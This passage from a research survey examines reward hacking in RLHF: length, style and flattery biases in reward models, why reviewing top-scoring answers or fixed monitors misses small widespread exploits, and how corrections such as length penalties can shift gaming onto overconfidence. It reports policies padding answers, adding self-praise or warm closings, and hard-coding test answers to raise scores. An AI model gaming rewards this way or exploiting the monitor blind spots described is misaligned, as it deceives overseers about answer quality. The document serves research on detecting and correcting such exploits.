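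The correlations were weak but widespread. Their average size was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how answers ranked. Some individual styles had stronger correlations. For example, all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The measure does not control for quality, so such text may have scored higher because it was better.

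Style would be especially hard for a reviewer to spot, since a policy could adopt it through small choices of wording throughout an answer. But these correlations pool answers to different prompts. For length, pooling made the correlation about three times as large as within a single prompt, so style may also matter less when a reward model compares several answers to the same prompt, as in GRPO.

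## What a reviewer of the top scores sees when most scores rise a little

The main argument for reviewing top scores is that an expert who reads the highest-scoring answers will find a rare trick that adds many points to each answer that uses it. Whether the expert also finds padding or flattery depends on how many answers contain it and how many points it adds to each. Two features that raise the average score by the same amount can have quite different effects on the top scores.

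### One average gain, spread in three ways

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers whose scores, before training, are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training then adds a surface feature that no answer had before, and the mean score rises by 0.3. An expert reads the 100 highest-scoring answers, which takes ten hours at six minutes each.

Every answer might have gained 0.3 points, 500 answers might have gained 6 points each, or a random half of the answers might have gained 0.6 points each. The table shows what the expert would find in each case.

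| | Every answer gains 0.3 | 500 answers gain 6 | A random half gains 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score in the top 100 (2.3 before training) | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Answers with the feature in the top 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Answers with the feature in a random 100 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Answers with the feature in the bottom 100 | 100 | 0 | 16 |
| Share of the total gain in the top 100 | 1% | 20% | 2% |

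Reviewing the top scores works very well when 500 answers gain 6 points each. The best ordinary answer scores about 3.7, so the top 100 are all exploits, and their scores alone would make the expert suspicious.

If adding a feature raises every answer's score by 0.3, the ranking stays the same. A reviewer who reads the top 1% therefore sees the answers that would have ranked there anyway, each with the feature added. Because every answer gains the same amount, these answers account for only 1% of the total gain.

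When a random half gains 0.6, the feature becomes steadily more common as the score $s$ rises:

$$P(\text{feature} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6(s - 0.3)}}$$

About 45% of answers that score 0 have the feature, compared with 74% of those that score 2. The share is 84% among the 100 top-scoring answers and 50% in a random sample.

So in all three cases the expert can see the feature, which is at least as common among the top scores as elsewhere, but it looks ordinary. If 84 of 100 good answers end with a friendly offer of more help, the expert may conclude that the model simply writes that way. The top 100 alone don't show whether the starting model wrote such endings just as often, or whether they are less common among lower scores. Someone who knows an earlier model has a vague baseline, which may be why the testers of the GPT-4o update sensed a change in tone but couldn't name it.

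Reading 100 random answers from the same policy would help when half of all answers have the feature. The feature then appears in 84 of the top 100 answers and about 50 of the random ones, a gap of more than five standard errors. When every answer has the feature, both samples contain it 100 times, so comparing them reveals nothing. The starting model's answers to the same prompts are a safer baseline because they would reveal the change in either case.

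A feature can also be completely absent from the top scores. Suppose the weaker half of the answers, rather than a random half, gains 0.6. The mean still rises by 0.3, but none of these answers can score above 0.6, so the top 100 won't include any of them. This could happen if a policy mainly padded its answers to questions it couldn't answer well.

### Strong correlations are visible at the top

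Length varies by degree, so its visibility depends on how closely it follows the score. If length and score have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, the average length of the top 1% by score is

$$\frac{\varphi(2.326)}{0.01}\, r \approx 2.67\,r$$

standard deviations above the overall average. Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and 2.326 is the cutoff for the top 1%. The table applies this to several correlations.

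| Correlation of length and score | Average length of the top 1% | Share of the top 1% that is longer than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 1.9 standard deviations above the mean | over 99% |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 96% |
| 0.32 | 0.85 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 61% |

Singhal and colleagues measured the two highest correlations on WebGPT and Stack. With correlations that strong, almost all the top answers would be long, and a reviewer would almost certainly notice. When the correlation is 0.1, the top 100 answers include 61 that are longer than average, compared with 50 in a random sample, and few reviewers would notice the difference.

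Newer reward models fall between these extremes. A reviewer who ranks answers to different prompts together sees the pooled correlation between length and score, which averaged 0.32 in the tests by Fein and colleagues, rather than the much weaker correlation within each prompt. Much of the extra length among the top-scoring answers could therefore come from questions that call for long answers and also tend to get high scores, so the reviewer might suspect a length bonus where there is hardly any.

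A program can check whether reward correlates with length by counting the words in all 10,000 answers, so nobody needs to read them. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots length against reward for 4,000 answers from a starting model, before any reinforcement learning, and the chart shows a strong correlation. A chart made after training may show a weaker one, because once nearly every answer is close to the length limit, little variation in length remains to correlate with reward.

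### Planted biases in a controlled experiment

In ordinary training, researchers can't tell exactly when exploitation begins because they can't observe the true reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second judge adds 0.5 points if the answer contains a chosen surface feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record both parts.

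The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. The planted features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, self-praise and a rigid three-part layout. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature. The exceptions were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, which the researchers suggest were too rare in those datasets for the policy to discover in time.

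Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation to the point where two conditions were met. The average gap between the total and the rubric score had reached roughly 0.1, which means about a fifth of the answers were earning the bonus, and the feature appeared in at least 15% to 30% of answers with a total of 0.99 or more. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent onset. The table gives these onsets and the estimates of two detectors, which did not see the rubric score separately.

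| Planted feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, "feel free" closing | 91 | 0.91 | 86 | missed |
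| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 | missed |

#### Which features the policy exploits first

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success (a rubric score above 0.5) in the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A ratio of 1 means no association. With a ratio of 0.53, about 5.6% of successful answers would contain self-praise if 10% of unsuccessful ones did.

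On each dataset, the features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. If so, the earliest exploits would be the hardest for a reviewer to recognise, because they would appear in answers that were good anyway.

The evidence for this is thin. Only two ratios exceed 1, and only slightly, so it is more accurate to say that features associated with failure took longer to spread. The researchers also changed the size of the bonus in two runs, but their figures don't clearly support their conclusion that the pattern held. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout had a higher ratio than the "feel free" closing (0.88 compared with 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 compared with 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1. These two runs used different datasets, which may explain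 the reversal, but that would mean the dataset matters as well as the ratio.

How common a behavior is early in training isn't a reliable guide to whether it will dominate later, either. *SimHack* (2026) describes a coding environment where openly hard-coded test answers were at first much rarer than other wrong solutions that passed the example tests, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

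Once exploitation began, most features spread fast. The "feel free" closing went from 20% to 60% of the top-scoring answers in 18 steps. But the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

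Exploiting the bias also harmed the policy. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark could miss such harm, since the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a planted bias.

#### Why the fixed monitors missed half the runs

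CHERRL's planted features were common among the top-scoring answers by design. The bonus lets an answer with a rubric score of only 0.49 reach a total of 0.99. The hard part for the detectors was therefore recognising the feature as a problem.

The fixed monitor was a language model that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and judged each step separately. It raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs. A second version that was also given the total scores missed the same three. On VerInstruct, the monitor flagged self-praise 146 steps before the onset, so it may have reacted to something else.

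Small samples can't fully explain the misses. When a closing phrase appears in 60% of answers, a sample of three has a 94% chance of including it. More likely, the monitor processed the phrases but didn't classify them as a problem, because there is little to object to in a health answer that ends by inviting more questions.

The instructions given to such monitors can make this worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a judge prompt for rating a single response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, where 7 means the response makes little genuine attempt at the task. The padded pasta answer would get a very low rating on this scale because it answers the question correctly.

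The detection agent instead compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature had changed, wrote code to count it, and narrowed the search to the steps where the count rose. It found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents with access to the same logs also found all six, though less precisely, so the ability to count and compare may matter more than this agent's design. The detection agent did not always identify the right feature, and described the "feel free" run as length inflation.

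The agent also used about 17 times as much text as the monitor, so the two didn't have equal budgets. But a run costs under five cents, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

People can recognise these features once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers by how strongly they showed the planted feature, without seeing the training step or the score. Any two of them gave the same label 85% of the time. They had a definition of the feature, which a reviewer of real training would not have.

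Wang and colleagues advise auditors to find a candidate feature, count it at widely spaced checkpoints and then read closely around the point where it becomes more common. They advise against inspecting only the latest high-scoring outputs. High-scoring answers can still suggest candidates, and the agent read them for this purpose. In an exploratory run, a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It identified the "empower" exploit but dated it to step 631, more than 500 steps too late.

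These results come from a small policy and a bonus worth half the rubric's range, far larger than the gains in the pasta example. Each run had only one planted bias. The researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The monitors also didn't select answers by score, so CHERRL doesn't directly test top-score review. No published study appears to compare top-score review with random review for length, agreement, confidence or formatting. The claim that top-score review misses small, widespread gains is based on arithmetic like the example above and on indirect evidence like CHERRL. CHERRL's logs would suit a direct test, in which experts would have equal time to read either the top answers, a random sample, or pairs of answers from before and after training.

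### Methods that can find small shifts

#### Counting a feature over time

Counting can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Later counts showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The word was therefore about 80 times as common per answer with that personality as without it.

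To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The company did not publish how much higher. It reports that use of the words also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality.

Someone has to suggest what to count. In this case, users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. The first increase still didn't look alarming.

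Flattery and padding are harder to count than uses of a word, but a language model can label them. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides a prompt for a judge model to check an answer for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary verbosity. The judge marks a feature only if it doesn't serve the user, so a long answer shouldn't be marked as verbose if the question needs one. The labels depend on the model's judgment of what serves the user, so people would need to check a sample.

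*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks for changes without a preset list of what to find. It applies the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, at every checkpoint. For each feature, it tracks the average strength and the share of examples in which the feature is active. Together, these two measures could help distinguish a strong change in a few answers from a slight change in many. The method also identifies features that rise and fall with the training reward, though someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

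#### Sampling across the score range

An expert who can read only 100 answers could take 50 from the top and 50 from the bottom. In the example where a random half gained 0.6, about 43 of the top 50 would have the feature, but only about 7 of the bottom 50. This difference is larger than the one between the top and a random sample. However, the best and worst answers also differ in quality, so a feature that is more common at the top is only a candidate explanation for the higher scores. Reading answers spread evenly across the score range would show whether the feature becomes common gradually, as expected from a small bonus, or appears only among the highest scores.

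#### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Comparing answers to the same prompt from before and after training removes differences between prompts. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used a language model to compare 30 such pairs for each of two training runs of a coding agent. In the better run, the language model noted more tool calls after training in 73% of pairs and a longer record of work in 53%.

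On 100 shared tasks from a coding benchmark, that run also turned 18 failures into passes and only one pass into a failure. The agent did more work and solved more problems, so the greater length was not a sign of exploitation. When reviewers suspect that length is raising the scores, they can also compare answers of similar length, as NRG does for rewards, and judge whether the later ones are better.

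#### Editing one feature

Researchers can test whether a reward model rewards a feature by changing that feature in an answer and scoring it again. But a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with film reviews, some with typos. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone relying on this single comparison would wrongly attribute the two-point rise to the first letter.

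Their solution is to rewrite the answer again, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is a rewrite without the feature, and the outer rewrite restores it. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter was zero.

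For several leading reward models of the time, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which may not be true for length. A model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add facts or examples, while one asked to shorten it has to choose what to drop. The result also shows only how the reward model scores edited text, and a policy may find ways to add length that the rewrites didn't include.

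Edits can also help reveal features that nobody suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, filtered those explanations using edited versions of the answers, and identified six candidate biases in one reward model.

### How many answers a review needs

Reviewers can compute the average reward without sampling, because training scores every answer. With 10,000 answers from before and 10,000 from after, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations is about 21 times its standard error. But better answers also raise the reward, so a rise alone doesn't show exploitation. Reviewers still need samples for measures that take effort, such as expert ratings of quality.

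Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, using a test at the 5% level. The number of answers needed from each checkpoint is

$$n = \frac{2(1 - \rho)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on the same prompts. With unrelated prompts $\rho$ is zero, and a shift of 0.3 requires about 175 answers per checkpoint. If the same prompts give results that correlate at 0.5, about 88 are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a more general formula for paired comparisons, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because it increases precision at no extra cost.

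Reviewers also need to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who asked the same version of a model the same questions twice and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between two checkpoints would be weak evidence of a real change.

Changes in how often a feature appears can be much easier to find. Detecting an increase from 10% of answers to 45%, as in the earlier worked example of agreement, requires about 25 answers per checkpoint, while detecting an increase from 10% to 20% requires about 200.

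Finding out whether people want the feature takes far more work. If they choose a padded answer over a plain one 55% of the time, as in the pasta example, it takes about 780 comparisons to show that the split isn't even. At six minutes each, that is about two weeks of full-time work.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, discusses this kind of limit in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He argues that people could eventually understand most actions an AI system takes, but that it takes too many for them to study each one fully. Overseers therefore have to set a budget for each action, which determines how subtle a problem they can detect. He would like research on the trade-off between a few careful judgements and many quick ones.

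His main example is a change to a computer program that might contain a hidden vulnerability, which an expert could find with an extra hour of review. An extra hour on the padded pasta answer would reveal nothing more, since its only fault is a few unnecessary words. It would be better to have a program or a language model count the likely features first, then use ten hours of expert time for many short comparisons with the starting model's answers.

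Shlegeris also distinguishes a review process that handles too few cases from one whose results arrive too late. The "feel free" closing in CHERRL tripled its share of top-scoring answers in 18 training steps, so experts reviewing monthly could easily find it only after it had become the policy's normal way of ending an answer.

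## What happens when the reward for length is removed

If longer answers account for most of a reward gain, a policy trained without any reward for length should lose most of its improvement. Singhal and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this with penalties and rebalanced data. Later corrections change the reward model or its scores, aiming to remove only the bonus for length. In the cleanest comparisons, roughly 60% to 85% of the improvement in win rate remained. But the remaining improvement can include gains from other surface features, and in one experiment a length penalty left the policy more confident and less accurate.

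### Separate outputs for quality and length

*ODIN* (2024), an early correction, is the two-output reward model that Bu and colleagues found less accurate than a standard one at predicting raters' choices. Both outputs learn from the same preference pairs, but the training loss pushes information about length into one and information about quality into the other. Only the quality output is used to train the policy. Ideally, it would give both pasta answers 1.0, and the padded answer's extra 0.2 would come only from the length output.

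*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* also reports a poor result for a policy trained this way. The researchers rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model and used it for PPO. The resulting policy's answers were half as long as those from PPO with an ordinary reward model, but its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 11%, compared with 28% for ordinary PPO. The SFT model had won 26% before PPO. Adjusting the win rates for length didn't change the order.

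The same researchers made their own correction by training the reward model on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to change only their length or only their content. This shortened the policy's answers almost as much as ODIN did, but the win rate rose to 33%, so shorter answers need not be worse.

Both results are hard to interpret. The reward models in this comparison picked the better answer in only 49% to 51% of pairs on the original RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%, so it is unclear how one of them could improve a policy so much. The poor result for ODIN also comes from researchers proposing a rival method.

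### Subtracting the usual score for each length

A second kind of correction leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the usual score for answers of each length and subtract it. The corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

$$\Delta^*(A, B) = (r_A - r_B) - \big(\hat r(\ell_A) - \hat r(\ell_B)\big)$$

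where $\ell$ is an answer's length and $\hat r(\ell)$ is the usual score at that length. To find $\hat r$, they use locally weighted regression, which fits a line to answers of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. If answers as long as the padded pasta answer usually score 0.9, and answers as short as the plain one usually score 0.7, the padded answer's lead of 0.2 shrinks to zero.

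The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers really are better, the subtraction also removes the extra reward for their quality. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that lets developers subtract more or less of the trend when the assumption fails.

They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, and accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points. (They attribute this figure to the regression alone in their chart, but to a version combined with a length penalty in their text.) Simply subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character raised accuracy by 2.18 points. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the regression, but only to 0.21 with this penalty, which made some reward models favour short answers instead.

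Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores for training. They took five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. With ordinary scores, answers averaged 2,106 to 2,438 characters, depending on the combination of model and reward model. With corrected scores, they averaged 1,780 to 1,867 characters, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 7 to 10 points higher. The average over eight standard benchmarks was also 0.9 to 3.0 points higher, though still below its level before training.

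### Changing neurons that track style

A third approach changes the reward model's internal activity while it scores an answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, and word overlap with the question. They use 500 examples to find these neurons and record each one's median activity. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set the selected neurons to those medians:

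$$\Delta(A, B) = r(A, m^*) - r(B, m^*)$$

Here $m^*$ is the list of medians. These neurons now have the same values for both answers, so they can no longer make one score higher than the other. The edit affects less than 2% of the reward model's neurons.

One of their examples is the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The reward model FsfairX scored a long, heavily formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" 0.016 points above a short, correct one. After the edit, the correct answer led by 0.06 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the original lead gave the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of being chosen over the correct one, but it was enough to make the wrong answer the preferred one in a training pair.

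The edit had much less effect on average. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, it raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 86.0% for Huang and colleagues' calibration.

### How much of the improvement survives

Shinoda and colleagues also repeated the training experiment with the different corrections. They report both ordinary win rates, which don't discount length, and length-controlled ones. The table gives the ordinary win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and the average response lengths in characters for policies trained on FsfairX's scores.

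| Scores used for training | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Length | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1% | 1,968 | 40.2% | 1,507 |
| Ordinary | 49.7% | 2,368 | 58.6% | 1,931 |
| Length penalty | 46.9% | 1,881 | 54.6% | 1,611 |
| Calibration by regression | 47.1% | 1,929 | 51.3% | 1,522 |
| Neuron edit | 51.2% | 2,345 | 60.5% | 1,923 |

The calibration rows are close to the test the length argument needs, because the trained models' answers stayed within 2% of their original length. Llama still gained 15.0 points, or 85% of the 17.7 it gained when its answers were free to grow. Gemma gained 11.1 points instead of 18.4, or 61%. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so these percentages are rough. With a second reward model, calibration left the answers longer than before training, so that run isn't a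 clean comparison.

These shares are much higher than the 2% to 53% of reward gain that Singhal and colleagues could attribute to anything other than length in their standard runs. However, one measure is a judge's win rate and the other is the reward itself. Part of the missing 15% or 39% may also have been useful information that no longer fitted.

The neuron edit hardly changed the answers' length. Its small gains in win rate are within sampling error, so it provides little evidence of how much length contributed.

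Calibration replaced FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, a drawback that doesn't appear in the win rates. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes pairs in which the better answer is more elaborate in style and pairs in which it is plainer. Calibration reduced FsfairX's accuracy on the first kind from 88% to 60% and raised it on the second from 50% to 80%. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

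### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

A policy might also raise its score in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing the reward for one surface feature can shift optimisation onto another that accompanies it, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, with GRPO. The reward was

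$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra sentence of 20 tokens costs 1.6 points. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues had found to favour direct answers over hedged ones whether or not they were right. Lamparth and colleagues ran 600 training steps with each of three penalties, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

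| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

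MMLU is a multiple-choice test. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and here the model also stated the probability that each answer was right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The last row is a test of sycophancy in which the model is asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer.

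Under the strongest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers and got more TriviaQA questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. The changes in accuracy, confidence and AUROC were all statistically significant. MMLU accuracy held steady, so anyone who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. The sycophancy measures did not change significantly. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, caused the damage.

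Overconfidence, measured as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of that increase came from falling accuracy. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts, without lowering its stated confidence, would show much the same pattern. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

The strongest penalty also more than cancelled the reward for length. It brought the average answer to 170 tokens, well below the 192 before training. The milder penalty brought the average to 188, about where it had started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this result as an intermediate stage that four seeds were too few to confirm. It fits equally well with a penalty that causes harm only when it pushes answers below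 their usual length.

They acknowledge that they did not measure refusals or test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the rise. They trained only one policy, against one reward model and on one set of prompts.

### Six outcomes of a correction

To separate substitution from other failures, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether the average of any surface feature other than the targeted one changed:

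$$\Delta J = J(\pi') - J(\pi), \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy trained with the correction, $\pi$ the one trained without it, $J$ the average true quality and $\phi_j$ a surface feature such as confidence. The answers to the two questions give six outcomes.

| True quality | No other surface feature changed | Another surface feature changed |
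|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues classified the run with $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and stated confidence as the other feature.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, in which case a weaker one should work, or because the feature was partly useful, as length can be. Training policies with, say, a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction can distinguish the two causes. If one of these policies is better than the uncorrected one, the correction was too strong.

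Under these categories, any change in another feature counts as contamination, even a decrease. A length correction that also made the policy less flattering would be classed as a "contaminated" success, though few developers would object to it.

The outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate the bias. A correction based on human judgements may succeed where one based on a language model's judgements fails. Lamparth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because it concerns how developers build the correction and can affect any of the six outcomes.

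### Why scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish them

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by measuring how often it prefers the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

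The reason is that a fixed test set stays the same whichever model developers go on to train. Training changes how often the starting model's own answers appear, so its effects depend on which features go together in those answers. The proof uses a simple case, with a linear reward and normally distributed features. If the original reward adds $c$ points for each standard deviation of length, removing that bonus changes the average of another feature by

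$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c}{\beta}\,\rho_j$$

standard deviations, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting model's answers.

With a bonus of 0.1 points and a $\beta$ of 0.1, $c/\beta$ is 1. If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3 in the starting model, meaning its longer answers tend to be more hedged, removing the bonus raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If the two are uncorrelated, confidence doesn't change. The same rule applies to true quality, which falls if the longer answers were better and rises if they were worse.

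These possibilities combine to give four starting models, each with a different outcome. All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same.

In this formula, the change in confidence doesn't depend on how the reward model scores confidence. The length bonus had made hedged answers more common, and removing it reverses that. The same mechanism could explain the GRPO result. If the starting model's shorter answers were already more confident than its longer ones, a strong length penalty would raise confidence even if the reward model didn't reward confidence.

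Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in the size of the score differences. If a correction halves every difference, the ranking stays the same, but the policy trains as if $\beta$ had doubled. The policy may then change less just because the differences are smaller.

The proof shows that a fixed test can mislead, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with policy performance after PPO and 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection. Such tests are informative, but they don't fully predict these results.

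According to a second theorem, developers can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and all the relevant surface features on the trained policies' own answers. This is nearly true by definition, because those quantities define the outcome categories. In practice, developers need a substitute for true quality, such as accuracy on factual questions.

### A correction that passed one test and failed another

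Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. When they pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration removed most of the correlation between length and score, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037.

But training depends more on the correlation within each prompt, which the table shows before and after calibration. The last column compares the calibrated reward model's selected answers with the original model's, after controlling for length. A figure above 50% means calibration improved the selection.

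| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate of calibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt. Before calibration, only one had done so, and the other three had tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score also became stronger in three of the four models.

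This is probably because the calibration estimates one trend from the answers to all prompts. That trend is steeper than the one within a prompt, so subtracting it removes too much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was in the opposite direction. All five reward models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell by 3.6 points.

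The effects on win rates were small and did not follow the correlations closely. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its selection improved the most. Lamparth and colleagues used the method's default settings without tuning them for each reward model. They did not measure other surface features in this test, so the two clear declines on AlpacaEval could be either overcorrection or substitution.

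These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' report of better-trained policies. Their training experiments used reward models from 2024 that had a strong preference for length, while four of the five reward models in the re-test had little length preference left to remove.

The method of Fein and colleagues did better in the same test. It uses long and short answers to the same prompt to estimate a direction in the reward model's internal activations, then subtracts that direction. The correlation with length moved towards zero for all five reward models, and the selected answers improved for four. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate fell to 46.2%, so reducing a reward model's preference for length can make the selected answers worse.

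### Features that change with length

Substitution requires another feature that tends to change with length. Confidence is an obvious candidate, because hedges add words, which a length penalty discourages. Sycophancy may be another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

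That is roughly one sentence, and it is the opposite of the pasta example, where agreeing with the user added words. Telling people they were wrong probably takes more explanation than reassuring them, so a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic on questions of this kind. The result doesn't show that this happens in training, and sycophancy did not clearly change in the GRPO runs. The link also depends on the form of the answer. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict, the difference in length was only 15 characters and could have been chance.

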